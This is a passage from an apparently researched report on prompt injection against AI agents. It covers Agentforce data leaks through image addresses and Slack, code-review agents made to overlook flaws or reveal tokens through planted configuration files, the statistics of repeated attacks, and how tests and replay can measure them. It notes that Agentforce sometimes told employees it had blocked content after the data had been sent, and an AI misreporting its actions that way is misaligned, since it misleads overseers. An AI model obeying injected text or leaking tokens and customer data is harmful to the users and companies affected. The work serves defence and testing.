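Agentforce had a control meant to stop data from leaving, which Salesforce introduced after ForcedLeak, an earlier attack on the same product. PromptArmor explains that the control replaces any web address not on a trusted list before the user sees the agent's reply. In the ForcedLeak attack, according to Willison, the browser's list of permitted domains still included one that had expired, so the researchers registered it and received sales leads on their own server. Itay Ravia, whose laboratory discovered EchoLeak, told The Hacker News (2025) that ForcedLeak was a variant of EchoLeak.

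In the Russian news report *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM*, Antipov (2026) explains that SalesBleed got past the new control because the filter mishandled certain domain endings and special character sequences. The agent could therefore put the stolen data in the address of an image, which the browser requested automatically. Agentforce sometimes reported to the employee that it had blocked the content even though the data had already been sent.

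Data could also leave through Slack's link previews. The agent could reply in Slack conversations without asking the user to confirm and without clearly showing who had initiated the message, so an outsider could use it to send employees fraudulent messages from a source they trusted. The hostile record stayed in the system, so each later request about the same lead could trigger the attack again.

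Zenity reported the problems on 1 June. On 19 August it confirmed the fix for the address filter, and on 21 September it confirmed the last of the Slack changes, which require confirmation before posting. The Japanese news report *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* (三村, 2026) found no public evidence that anyone had used the attack against a real company.

These fixes closed ways out and limited what the agent could do unasked. The entry point is harder to close, because companies want strangers to fill in the form. Capsule Security had already discovered attacks that used public forms to get into both Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio, according to the OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (April 2026). Zenity warns that any agent that reads outside records, displays links or images and can reach sensitive data has "the same three ingredients sitting in the same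 place".

### When the file matters more than chance

The same hostile text can succeed or fail depending on how it reaches the model. Isbarov and colleagues tested this with agents that review code on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. An outsider proposes a change through a pull request, which contains a written description and the changed files. Some projects have an agent review each pull request automatically, using a credential called a token to access the project. In September 2026, a GitHub search found about 30,300 workflow files that referred to Anthropic's tool for this kind of work.

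For each test, the GitInject software created a temporary project on GitHub, submitted the hostile text, let the real review run, checked the outcome and deleted the project. Isbarov and colleagues tried eleven attacks on tools from four providers, and every provider's tool was vulnerable to at least one serious attack.

Coding agents also read a configuration file, such as CLAUDE.md, in which a project's owners give them instructions. The review tools loaded this file from the pull request itself. An outsider could therefore add a configuration file, and the agent would treat its contents as coming from the owners. Isbarov and colleagues ran two attacks on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, through both channels. They repeated each one five times on GitHub and on two other platforms, GitLab and Hugging Face:

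| Attack and channel | GitHub | GitLab | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlook a security flaw, configuration file | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Overlook a security flaw, description | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Reveal the token, configuration file | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Reveal the token, description | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

On GitHub and GitLab, the outcome depended on the channel and didn't change when the test was repeated. GitInject therefore suggests that how much an application trusts a source can matter more than chance. With only five runs, by the paper's calculation, 0 successes is consistent with a true success rate as high as 43.4%, and 5 successes with one as low as 56.6%. Those ranges don't overlap, so luck is unlikely to explain the difference between the channels.

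Google's Gemini tool showed the same contrast. Attempts to steal its API key, which gives access to the paid model, failed in all five runs through the description and succeeded in all five through the configuration file. For this test, Isbarov and colleagues had changed a GitHub setting to give reviews of outsiders' pull requests access to the project's secrets. Such reviews don't have this access by default.

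Vulnerability also depends on the model. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both configuration-file attacks, while GPT-4o-mini was vulnerable through either channel. Seven of the nine models were vulnerable to configuration-file attacks. Across two attacks on each of those seven, the attack succeeded through the configuration file but failed through the description in 10 of 14 comparisons. Hugging Face's agent may have given both channels the same level of trust, which would explain its different results, but Isbarov and colleagues did not examine it closely enough to confirm this.

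The token theft also depended on where GitHub's software stored the token. A standard step that copies the project's code for review writes the token into a settings file that the agent's commands can read. Simulated test environments don't contain that file. Of 14 attack routes that worked on GitHub, the simulator AgentDojo missed 10, and two others, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, missed all 14. None of the three was built to imitate GitHub's review system, but a company that relied on them would have judged a workflow safe even though an outsider could make it publish its own token.

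## How repeated attempts change attack success and security testing

Some prompt injections, such as the planted configuration file in GitInject, work every time. Many others work only occasionally, but an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. Defenders also need to repeat their tests, because a single run can miss an attack that works only occasionally. Even hundreds of runs can miss an attack that nobody thought to include in the tests.

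### From one attempt to many

Suppose each hostile email to the shop has a probability $p$ of getting a refund that the shop doesn't owe. One attempt fails with probability $1-p$. If the attempts are independent, so that the result of one does not affect the next, all $k$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The attacker therefore succeeds at least once with probability

$$P_k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt. Repeating it 90 times raises the chance of at least one success to about 60%, without any improvement in the attack itself. If $p$ is the chance of success per attempt, an attacker needs roughly $0.69/p$ attempts for a 50% chance of at least one success, which is 69 attempts when $p$ is 1% and about 690 when it is 0.1%. A defence that makes each attempt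 ten times less likely to work therefore forces the attacker to make about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. The extra attempts may take very little effort if a program sends the emails.

Researchers use "attack success rate" to mean either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. A scenario combines a task for the model, a place for hostile text, and a goal for the attacker. The formula above converts the first quantity into the second only if $p$ is the same for every scenario, and in practice $p$ varies a great deal between scenarios.

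### Why one average rate misleads

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 against Shade, an automated attack tool from the security company Gray Swan. Shade made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. With the model's extended reasoning switched on, 0.56% of the 8,000 attempts succeeded, or about 45. If every attempt had had the same chance, the expected number of broken scenarios would have been

$$40 \times \left(1 - (1-0.0056)^{200}\right) \approx 27$$

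Shade broke only 13 of the 40 scenarios, with between three and four successes in each on average. All 200 attempts failed on each of the other 27.

The successes were even more concentrated when Opus 5 operated a computer through its screen. The success rate per attempt was almost the same, at 0.54%, so the formula predicts that attacks would succeed at least once in about 9 of the 14 scenarios. They succeeded in only one, where about 15 of the 200 attempts worked, a rate of about 7.5%.

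The older Claude Opus 4.8 shows the same pattern with a higher attack success rate. In the coding test, 7.03% of attempts against it succeeded. If every scenario had that success rate, 200 attempts at each would almost certainly have broken all 40, but 17 were never broken.

A better model gives each scenario its own probability $\theta$ and describes how those probabilities are spread. A common choice is the beta distribution, which has two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and an average of $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. When $\alpha$ is well below 1 and $\beta$ is large, most scenarios have a probability very close to zero and a few have a much higher one. The chance that $k$ attempts all fail is $(1-\theta)^k$ in a single scenario. Averaging this over the distribution gives

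$$\int_0^1 (1-\theta)^k\, \frac{\theta^{\alpha-1}(1-\theta)^{\beta-1}}{B(\alpha,\beta)}\, d\theta = \frac{B(\alpha,\beta+k)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

Here $B$ is the beta function, the constant that makes the distribution's probabilities add up to one. Subtracting the result from 1 gives the expected share of scenarios broken within $k$ attempts. This is the beta-binomial model.

Two facts about the Opus 5 coding test, the 0.56% average and the 13 broken scenarios, are enough to set the two parameters. They come out at about $\alpha = 0.21$ and $\beta = 38$. The table compares the number of scenarios out of 40 that each model expects an attacker to break:

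| Attempts per scenario | Same chance in every scenario | Chance varies between scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 9.8 | 6.6 |
| 200 | 27 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 39.9 | about 20 |

The beta-binomial figure matches the test at 200 attempts because its parameters come from that test. The last row extrapolates from very little data, but it shows how much the two models can differ. If each attempt had the same chance of success in every scenario, 1,000 attempts would break essentially all of them. If the chance varied between scenarios, about half would remain unbroken, and each doubling of the attempts would break roughly an eighth of those that remained.

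In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) used this model to predict the results of long attacks from short ones. They studied jailbreaks, in which a user words a request so that a language model gives help it is supposed to refuse. They counted the successes in a limited number of attempts at each request, then chose the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that made those counts most likely. For a large number of attempts $N$, the share of requests that have not yet succeeded shrinks in proportion to $N^{-\alpha}$, so $\alpha$ controls how quickly the risk grows. Using 100 attempts per request, their best method predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline.

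Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of two attacks can reverse as attempts accumulate. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes simple random changes to the text of a request did worse than the ADV-LLM attack on the first attempt, but had succeeded on more requests by the fifteenth. This can happen when one attack has a small chance of success on many requests and the other has a large chance on a few. A company that tested each attack only once would underestimate the threat from random changes when attackers can retry.

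In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes the choice of the beta distribution. In attacks on five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, some with as many as 10,000 variations of each request, the exponent varied, although Feng and colleagues' formula requires it to be fixed. In Biroli's model it grows slowly with the number of attempts, so a formula with a fixed exponent would eventually underestimate the attacker's success. The disagreement affects forecasts for very large attacks, but in both models $p$ varies between requests.

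### One attempt and fifteen

Anthropic also reports results from a benchmark of indirect prompt injections that Gray Swan built with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several model developers. People competing to break leading models wrote the attacks for 28 scenarios, whose goals included stealing private data, destroying data and making unintended payments. The benchmark uses 1,130 attacks that worked well across different models. The table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds within one attempt and within fifteen, and what the simple formula would predict from the one-attempt figure:

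| Model | One attempt | Fifteen attempts | Prediction for fifteen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |

The formula overestimates attack success in every row, as expected if the chance of success varies. Repeated attempts still multiplied the attacker's chance of success by about ten for Opus 5 and by more than six for GPT-5.6 Sol.

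A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely to succeed than fifteen against Opus 5. Attacks on two other versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna, succeeded within fifteen attempts 30.4% and 43.9% of the time. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison, but it tested its own models without extra safeguards and its rivals' models through their public services, which may have safeguards of their own. The figures date from July 2026, and both companies have since released newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

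### Resending an attack and revising it

An attacker can make a second attempt by sending the same text again or by changing it. Resending works only if the outcome varies between runs, so the extra successes measure the system's randomness. Changing the text can work even against a fully repeatable model, and the extra successes then measure how well the attacker can find wording that works.

Nguyen and colleagues measured the effect of resending 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small and fairly old open model, without any rewording or trick. By their strictest automated check, no requests succeeded when the model gave one response to each, but half succeeded at least once when it gave 100 responses to each at a temperature of 0.8. One of the researchers read the responses and put the second figure at about 42%. The temperature was the default in Ollama, the program they used to run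 the model, so they had not raised it to help the attack.

Biroli's formula keeps the two budgets apart. For a given request, suppose an attacker tries $N$ random rewordings and gets $M$ responses to each. If a particular rewording has a probability $p$ of success per response, the overall chance is

$$1 - \left[\text{average of } (1-p)^M \text{ over rewordings}\right]^N$$

Every attempt with the same wording has the same $p$, so repeating a poor wording does not improve it. Suppose one wording in ten works 20% of the time and the others never work. An attacker who picks a wording at random and sends it 50 times has about a 10% chance of success. An attacker who sends 50 different wordings once each has about a 64% chance, although the average chance per attempt is 2% in both cases.

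Unlike someone rewording an attack at random, a determined attacker learns from failure. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this adds to attack success. Its collection contains 38,675 web pages with prompt injections, most of which a deployed browser agent had encountered on live websites between September 2025 and September 2026. In each test, the researchers placed an injection in a page, gave an agent an ordinary task involving that page, and checked whether the attacker's goal had been met. If not, one language model examined what the agent had done, and another used the first model's comments to rewrite the injection. The researchers then reset the environment and tried again, for up to 64 attempts in total.

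They ran this process on 1,024 tasks against each of seven agents. The last column of the table is a calculation from their first-attempt rates, using $1-(1-p)^{64}$. It gives the highest success rate that an attacker could expect from sending the original text 64 times, because any variation between tasks would lower it:

| Target | Original text, one attempt | Revised text, up to 64 attempts | Ceiling for resending |
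|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 73% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 32% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93.55% | 93% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.02% | 85% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 32% |

Chen and colleagues did not send the original text 64 times as a control, so part of each increase could come from the extra attempts alone. But for GPT-5.5, Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2, the revised attacks succeeded far more often than resending could have. GPT-5.5's first-attempt rate is based on only five successes, but even if the true rate were twice as high, the ceiling for resending would be about 47%. For the other four agents, the ceiling is too high to show whether the revisions helped. It is probably much higher than resending would achieve, because successes tend to cluster in a few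 tasks, as they did for Opus 5.

The attacker's goal also made a large difference. Against Sonnet 5, revised attacks succeeded in 40.57% of the tasks where the attacker wanted only to change the agent's answer, but in 7.90% of those where the agent had to change something in an application. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 81.43% and 28.52%. Getting the shop's assistant to issue a refund is in the second, harder group. Five of the seven agents were still vulnerable to more than half of the attacks in that group.

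A test that replays known attacks therefore gives little idea of what a persistent attacker could do. Anthropic makes the same criticism of fixed benchmarks, which is why it uses Shade. But in the coding test, Shade had learned its attacks against earlier models in the same scenarios before Anthropic used it on Opus 5. An attacker trained directly on Opus 5 might have succeeded in more than 0.56% of attempts.

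### How many attempts a real attacker gets

Anthropic replies that its tests deliberately favour the attacker. Shade practises on the same scenarios it is later scored on, and it gets up to 200 attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know how their target has set up its system, and each further attempt raises the risk of being noticed.

A simple calculation shows how much detection can help. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and each failure has a probability $d$ of alerting the shop, which then blocks the attacker for good. The chance that the attacker succeeds before the shop blocks them is

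$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,d}$$

At Opus 5's average rate of 0.56%, an attacker with unlimited attempts would succeed 36% of the time if the shop noticed one failure in a hundred, and about 5% of the time if it noticed one in ten. Detection can therefore make up for a good deal of weakness in the model if failures are visible. When an injection fails, the assistant may answer the email as usual, and nobody at the shop has a reason to look unless software checks incoming text for hidden instructions.

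Attackers can also spread their attempts across many victims. Anthropic points out that one hostile passage on a public web page can affect any agent that reads it. If 1,000 agents at different companies read the page, and each has a 0.56% chance of obeying it, the attacker can expect five or six successes. No company would see more than one attempt. The expected number depends only on the average chance, so it would be the same if some agents were more vulnerable and others less, as long as the average stayed at 0.56%.

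An attacker can also practice where the victim can't see the failures, because anyone can buy access to most commercial models and test an attack on a privately run copy of a similar application. The attack may not work on the victim's system, since the real tools and instructions will differ from the attacker's guess. But Shade's coding attacks were developed against other models and still succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. Limits on attempts seem to offer the most protection when the attacker must use the victim's own system to find out what works.

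### What a single test run can miss

Defenders usually test a system far fewer times than attackers could attack it. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) examined how reliably a single response reflects a model's behaviour. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using every combination of four temperatures and five random seeds. Another language model labelled each of the 70,080 responses as a refusal, partial help or full compliance.

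A request "flips" if its five responses at one temperature do not all get the same label. Averaged over the four models, 7.8% of requests flipped at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. The flips at temperature 0 came partly from the small numerical differences that affect greedy decoding and partly from the labelling model, which sometimes gave identical texts different labels. Some flips were only between refusal and partial help, and when Larsen counted partial help as a refusal, the share of requests that flipped anywhere across the 20 settings fell from 24.9% to 11.4%.

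For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, he calculated how often a single response would mislead a tester. Across all temperatures, the label of a single response differed from the majority label of the 20 for about 7.6% of requests. The error was 1.3% at temperature zero, where he compared each response with the majority of five, and 9.7% at temperature 1. Taking the majority of three responses cut the overall error to about 5%, and taking the majority of ten cut it to about 2%.

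The majority label is a reasonable target for describing typical behaviour but a poor one for assessing security. A request that the model refuses 19 times out of 20 counts as refused, yet an attacker who repeats it would get through after about 20 attempts on average. Larsen also found that the model complied at least once in 454 of the 3,504 combinations of request and model. Among those 454, an attacker would need only about two attempts in the median case. This median doesn't represent the typical request, because it excludes combinations with no compliance in 20 responses.

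Instability varied by topic. Larsen classed 89.3% of the copyright-related requests to Llama 3.1 8B as unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 responses agreed, but none of those about self-harm. A tester with limited time would therefore do better to repeat the borderline cases than to repeat all cases equally. Larsen tested direct requests to small models, and the results may differ for hidden instructions in an agent's context.

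### Success rates that depend on how testers count

Published success rates can also vary greatly with how responses are judged, even when the attack and the model stay the same. Nguyen and colleagues tried eight jailbreak methods on three open models and judged the results in three ways. One method translated requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96.0% according to a check for refusal phrases, but 2.7% according to a language model that judged whether the response gave specific and convincing help.

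Much of this gap came from responses that were useless to an attacker. For one of the models, 31 of the 50 final responses just translated the request back into English, and the first check counted them as successes because they contained no refusal. The translation attack ranked first of the eight under that check and last under the other.

The number of attempts also changed how the attack methods ranked. Against one model, a method that repeatedly reworded a request had a 64% success rate, compared with 32% for a method based on nested fictional stories. The rewording method was allowed up to 25 responses per request, and the story method only one. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed each method five responses, the story method had a 66% success rate and the rewording method 16%. They also reduced the number of separate searches the rewording method ran, so the response limit may not explain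 the whole reversal. They tested only 50 requests and do not claim statistical significance.

Tests of agents can avoid part of this problem, because a program can check whether a refund went out or an email reached the attacker's address. Chen and colleagues used such checks wherever the attacker's goal was to change something in an application. Testers still have to report the number of attempts with the result. A "2% attack success rate" could mean that one attempt in 50 works, or that an attacker with 200 attempts succeeds in only 2% of scenarios, which would make the assistant far safer.

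### What a series of clean runs can rule out

Suppose the shop tests its assistant against an attack $n$ times and the attack never works. If the true success rate were $p$, such a clean series would have had a probability of $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \ln(1-p) = \frac{\ln 0.05}{n} \approx -\frac{3}{n} \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

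The last step relies on $\ln(1-p)$ being close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. After 100 clean runs, the shop can rule out success rates above about 3%, and after 300, above about 1%. An attack that works 1% of the time is dangerous, since an attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean runs. The approximation is slightly too high for a very short series, and the exact limit after ten clean runs is 26% rather than 30%. The exact calculation also gave Suzuki's limit of 45% after five identical runs.

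The bound assumes that the runs are independent, but many security tests repeat a small number of scenarios, which breaks that assumption. One example is a test that Anthropic commissioned for auto mode in Claude Code. Auto mode uses a classifier to check each tool call, so the user no longer has to approve every action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Trajectory Labs tried 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts worked against Opus 5 in auto mode, and the results for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 were the same.

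Treating these as 720 independent tests gives a limit of 3/720, or 0.42%. But the ten runs of each scenario share the same hostile text, task and tools. If the scenario alone determines the outcome, repeat runs add no information, so Trajectory Labs in effect ran 72 tests and the limit is 3/72, or 4.2%. The GitInject results suggest that scenarios can determine outcomes in this way, because most of its repeated attacks worked either every time or never.

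Real tests usually fall between these extremes. Statisticians often describe the overlap with a correlation $\rho$ between two runs of the same scenario, and estimate the equivalent number of independent tests as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{720}{1 + 9\rho}$$

The 9 is the number of repeats after the first. With $\rho = 0$ the result is 720, with $\rho = 0.5$ it is about 131, and with $\rho = 1$ it is 72. If no run succeeds, testers cannot estimate $\rho$, because every run has the same outcome. To find out how often new attacks work, a tester with 720 runs available would generally learn more from 720 different scenarios than from ten runs each of 72. Repeats are useful for finding out whether a particular attack works occasionally.

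### A clean test and a new attack

Even the 4.2% limit applies only to attacks like the 72 in the test. Anthropic had not seen the scenarios, which made the test fairer than one with familiar attacks. But the attacks came from a search for weaknesses in an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and nobody had adapted them to Opus 5 or to auto mode.

The attacks rarely worked against the newer Claude models even with auto mode and its other safeguards switched off, succeeding in an average of 0.09% of attempts. At that rate, 720 independent attempts would produce no successes about half of the time. The zero success rate with auto mode on therefore gives little evidence about how much protection the mode itself adds. The same attacks worked more often against GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeding in 5.83% of attempts in a comparable mode of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex.

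Anthropic published the results on 7 August 2026 and made auto mode the default for many customers a week later. On 26 August the security researcher Johann Rehberger, writing as wunderwuzzi, described an attack on the same model and mode in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026). A user asked Claude Code to summarise a web page, and a series of steps that each looked reasonable led the agent to run the attacker's code.

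According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, Rehberger ran three versions of the attack five times each, and they succeeded between 60% and 80% of the time. He called the results "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive". Three successes in five runs are consistent with a true rate from about 15% to 95%. Even 15% is far above the limits from the commissioned test, so chance can't explain the difference between the two results.

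The difference comes from what each test sampled. Trajectory Labs measured how often a fixed set of attacks worked, while Rehberger designed an attack for this target and then measured how reliably it worked. His 15 runs show how much the outcome varied once he had a working attack, but not how much effort it took to find one or how often Claude Code would fail on ordinary web pages.

The two tests may concern different types of attack. Willison (2026) first described Rehberger's attack as a prompt injection. He later accepted a reader's point that the model never followed malicious instructions from the website, and he now calls it a "confused environment attack", in which the files around the agent cause the harm. A benchmark that contains only hidden instructions would miss this kind of attack, however many times a tester ran the benchmark.

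Rehberger reported the attack to Anthropic. By his account, the company replied that auto mode was working as designed and was "not a security guarantee". Anthropic had also said in its August announcement that the mode does not eliminate risk, and had recommended that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

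## What deterministic decoding fixes and what it leaves

If engineers removed every source of variation between runs, the shop's assistant would always give the same output for the same context. None of the commercial services that Suzuki tested did this, and small numerical differences can change an answer even at temperature zero. Still, the hypothetical shows how much of the danger comes from chance. Investigations and tests would be more reliable, and an attacker could no longer succeed simply by resending a failed email. But an attacker who found an email that worked could count on it working again.

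### Replaying an incident

Suppose the assistant refunds £4,471 for the cracked kettle because it has put the order number in the amount field. An investigator can replay that run without a deterministic model, as long as the application kept a record of it. Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, describe a tool that saves the input and output each time an agent calls the model, calls a tool or chooses its next step. In a full replay, each of these steps returns its saved output, so the surrounding code runs again without calling the model. *PACE* (2026), which describes a system for controlling agents' tool calls, also replays saved model outputs. It reports any run with fresh model calls separately, as a "non-deterministic replication".

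Developers can also use recordings to check whether a fix works. A test can supply the model's original request for £4,471 and run the new version of the refund tool, which should refuse it. Chawla and Koul call this cut-point replay. If the test also supplied the refund tool's saved result, it would show the payment going out even if the tool had been fixed. Chawla and Koul compared the two approaches on six incidents, including a refund much like this one, an invoice in the wrong currency and a deleted production file. In all six, cut-point tests rejected the faulty code and accepted the fix, while tests that replayed every step rejected both.

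Chawla and Koul simulated the model in all six incidents, so the results provide little evidence of how the method would work with a live one. Each recording also covers only one input. They fixed the refund incident with a flat cap on the amount. A £500 cap would stop the £4,471 refund, but if the next customer's order number were 212, the assistant could refund £212 for a £38 kettle and the test would still pass.

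A deterministic model would let an investigator change something and run the model again, for example deleting the white-on-white paragraph from a hostile email to see whether the refunds stop. One run of each version would be enough to show that the deletion changed the outcome. With sampling it wouldn't be, because if the model followed the paragraph's instructions 60% of the time, the attack would fail in 40% of reruns even with the paragraph still in place. Even with a deterministic model, deleting a harmless paragraph as a control would be sensible, because any small edit can change the output.

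Developers would benefit before an incident too. A regression test checks that something that used to work still works. If its result can't change by chance, a new failure means that something has changed. Hydari and Iqbal recommend deterministic or seeded runs for regression tests, to help developers trace a change in behaviour to the prompt, a tool's schema, the parsing code or the model version. They add that such tests don't show that the deployed application will behave deterministically.

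### What to record and keep fixed

Rerunning the model exactly requires much more than a saved prompt and a seed. This table combines Hydari and Iqbal's list of what to control at each layer with the versions that *PACE* records:

| Part of the run | What to save or keep fixed |
|---|---|
| Context | The full text of every model call, including retrieved passages, stored memory and tool descriptions |
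| Model and serving | The exact model version, serving software, settings and hardware |
| Decoding | Temperature, top-p, top-k and seed |
| Application code | The code version, parsing rules, retries, timeouts and security settings |
| Tools and environment | Every tool result, with the time and the state of any live data |

*PACE* stores hashes (short fingerprints) of some prompts. An investigator can compare hashes to tell whether a prompt has changed, but cannot recover the old prompt from its hash, so they also need the text.

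Live tools are an easily overlooked source of variation. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) points out that rerunning an agent against changed data tests something different from rerunning it against a saved response. For example, a new order lookup might show that the shop has since refunded the kettle.

Saving everything creates a privacy problem, because the records contain customers' messages and perhaps passwords. Chronicle removes sensitive values before it stores a record. But this changes the text, so even a deterministic model might respond differently when given the redacted version.

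The records must also be trustworthy. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agents, observes that "a log anyone can edit is not evidence." Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, proposes signing each record and including a hash of the one before it, so that later tampering breaks the chain. Zhou also uses replay to check whether a provider ran the model it claims to have run. If a substituted model passes $n$ such checks, the rate at which it differs from the declared model is probably no higher than

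$$\varepsilon = 1 - \alpha^{1/n}$$

where $\alpha$ is the accepted risk of error. With $\alpha$ at 5% and 100 passed checks, the limit is about 3%, the same as for 100 clean security tests. In practice, ordinary variation makes these checks harder to interpret. Zhou compared nine models from seven providers and found that their consistency differed by a factor of 5.8.

### The context keeps changing

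Resending a malicious email to a deterministic assistant is pointless only if the rest of the context is also the same. If the assistant's instructions include the current date, the same email sent the next day produces a new context. A new message in the thread or an updated price list would also change the context. The attacker can't choose these changes, but each one gives the attack another chance to work.

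Even trivial edits to a prompt can change a model's answer. *perturber* (2026), which describes a tool for making such edits automatically, gives examples of multiple-choice questions that a model answered correctly until an edit changed the wording or added spaces. In one case, the answer changed from "Water changes to a gas as it boils" to "Liquid water holds its shape". A second model judged that each edited question kept its original meaning. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often an edit changes an answer. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which formatting alone changed a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points, but that is an extreme result from older models.

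The wording of instructions seems to affect an agent's particular actions more than its general behaviour. *Read and Ignore* (2026) reworded the instructions to two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, in an 80-run pilot. Each model kept its broad habits, such as Qwen's habit of repeatedly rereading files and writing none. But in one scenario, Qwen stated that it needed an instruction in 60% of runs with the original prompt, 0% with one rewording and 100% with another. One model's attempts to probe the boundaries of its environment fell from about three turns per run to almost none. Security rules usually concern particular actions, so stable general behaviour offers limited reassurance.

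Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, makes the connection formal. For a deterministic decision rule $h$, such as a model that approves or refuses a refund, Maloyan proves that

$$V(h) \leq 1 - R(h)$$

Here $V$ is the rule's vulnerability to attacks that make small changes to the input, and $R$ is the probability that its decision stays the same under such changes. A rule that keeps its decision 97% of the time has a vulnerability of at most 3%. The rule is already deterministic, so all remaining vulnerability comes from its sensitivity to input. The result applies to a fixed family of attacks. Because $R$ is an average over small changes, one wording could still succeed every time even when $R$ is high.

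Testers can't check every wording. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ sequences of 20 tokens. Conventional code doesn't need that many tests, because a condition such as "the order is at most 30 days old" specifies the result for every order. A deterministic model also gives a fixed answer to every email, but nobody has written down what those answers are or why.

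### An example with one decisive step

Suppose the assistant has read a hostile email and has only two options: issue a refund or send an ordinary reply. The attacker has ten versions of the email. With sampling at temperature 1, each version gets the refund with a probability of 0.05. If the attacker tries all ten, the chance of at least one refund is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

Under greedy decoding, the assistant always takes the more likely option. For each of the ten versions of the attack, that is the ordinary reply, which has a 95% probability under the model, so all ten fail however many times the attacker sends them.

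Now suppose one of the ten has a probability of 0.6. With sampling, the attacker's chance rises to

$$1 - 0.95^{9} \times 0.4 \approx 0.75$$

Under greedy decoding, the chance of a refund is 100% for that version of the email, because the refund is now the more likely option. The attacker can send the same email again and get another refund, provided that the rest of the context stays the same.

Other temperatures follow from the softmax formula. With two options, if an attack has probability $p$ at temperature 1, its probability $p_T$ at temperature $T$ satisfies

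$$\frac{p_T}{1-p_T} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/T}$$

In the table, a weak version has a probability of 0.05 at temperature 1 and a strong version has 0.6. The last two columns give the chance of at least one success when the attacker tries ten versions once each:

| Temperature | One weak version | One strong version | Ten weak | Nine weak, one strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 55% | 87% | 93% |
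| 1 | 5% | 60% | 40% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0.3% | 69% | 3% | 70% |
| 0 (greedy) | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Lowering the temperature makes the model choose the more likely of two options more often, and greedy decoding makes it choose that option every time. The attacker therefore needs to find only one wording that pushes the probability of a refund above 50%.

With more than two options, greedy decoding can choose the attacker's action even when its probability is below 50%. If the assistant assigns a probability of 40% to a refund, 35% to a reply and 25% to a handover to staff, greedy decoding always issues the refund, although 60% of sampled runs would not. Something similar can happen when an answer takes many tokens and a refusal can begin in more ways than the tool call. If three possible openings of a refusal have a probability of 20% each and the only opening of the tool call has 40%, greedy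 decoding picks the tool call even though a refusal has a total probability of 60%.

Greedy decoding makes the search harder in one respect, because it hides how close a failed email came to working. Repeated attempts with sampling would distinguish an email that succeeds 5% of the time from one that succeeds 49% of the time, but both fail every time under greedy decoding. An attacker with a copy of the model can still sample from it or read its scores directly, whatever settings the shop uses.

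Attackers can use as much randomness as they like in their own tooling. When Sneh and colleagues rewrote tool descriptions to make a model more likely to choose those tools, they kept the target model at temperature zero. They ran the model that proposed new wording at 0.5, because at zero it got stuck repeating the same suggestion.

### Attack success at different temperatures

Researchers often test attacks at temperature zero because it makes comparisons more stable. *SEAL* (2026), a study of attacks through tools, follows this practice but also reports substantial success when the target model samples its output.

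Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Steering*, measured the effect of temperature on attacks through an agent's long-term memory. In each test, they had the agent store an instruction to always use a particular tool, then cleared the conversation and gave it an ordinary task. The agent had two versions of the tool, one labelled safe and the other risky, and had instructions to prefer the safe one. The attack succeeded if the agent used the risky one.

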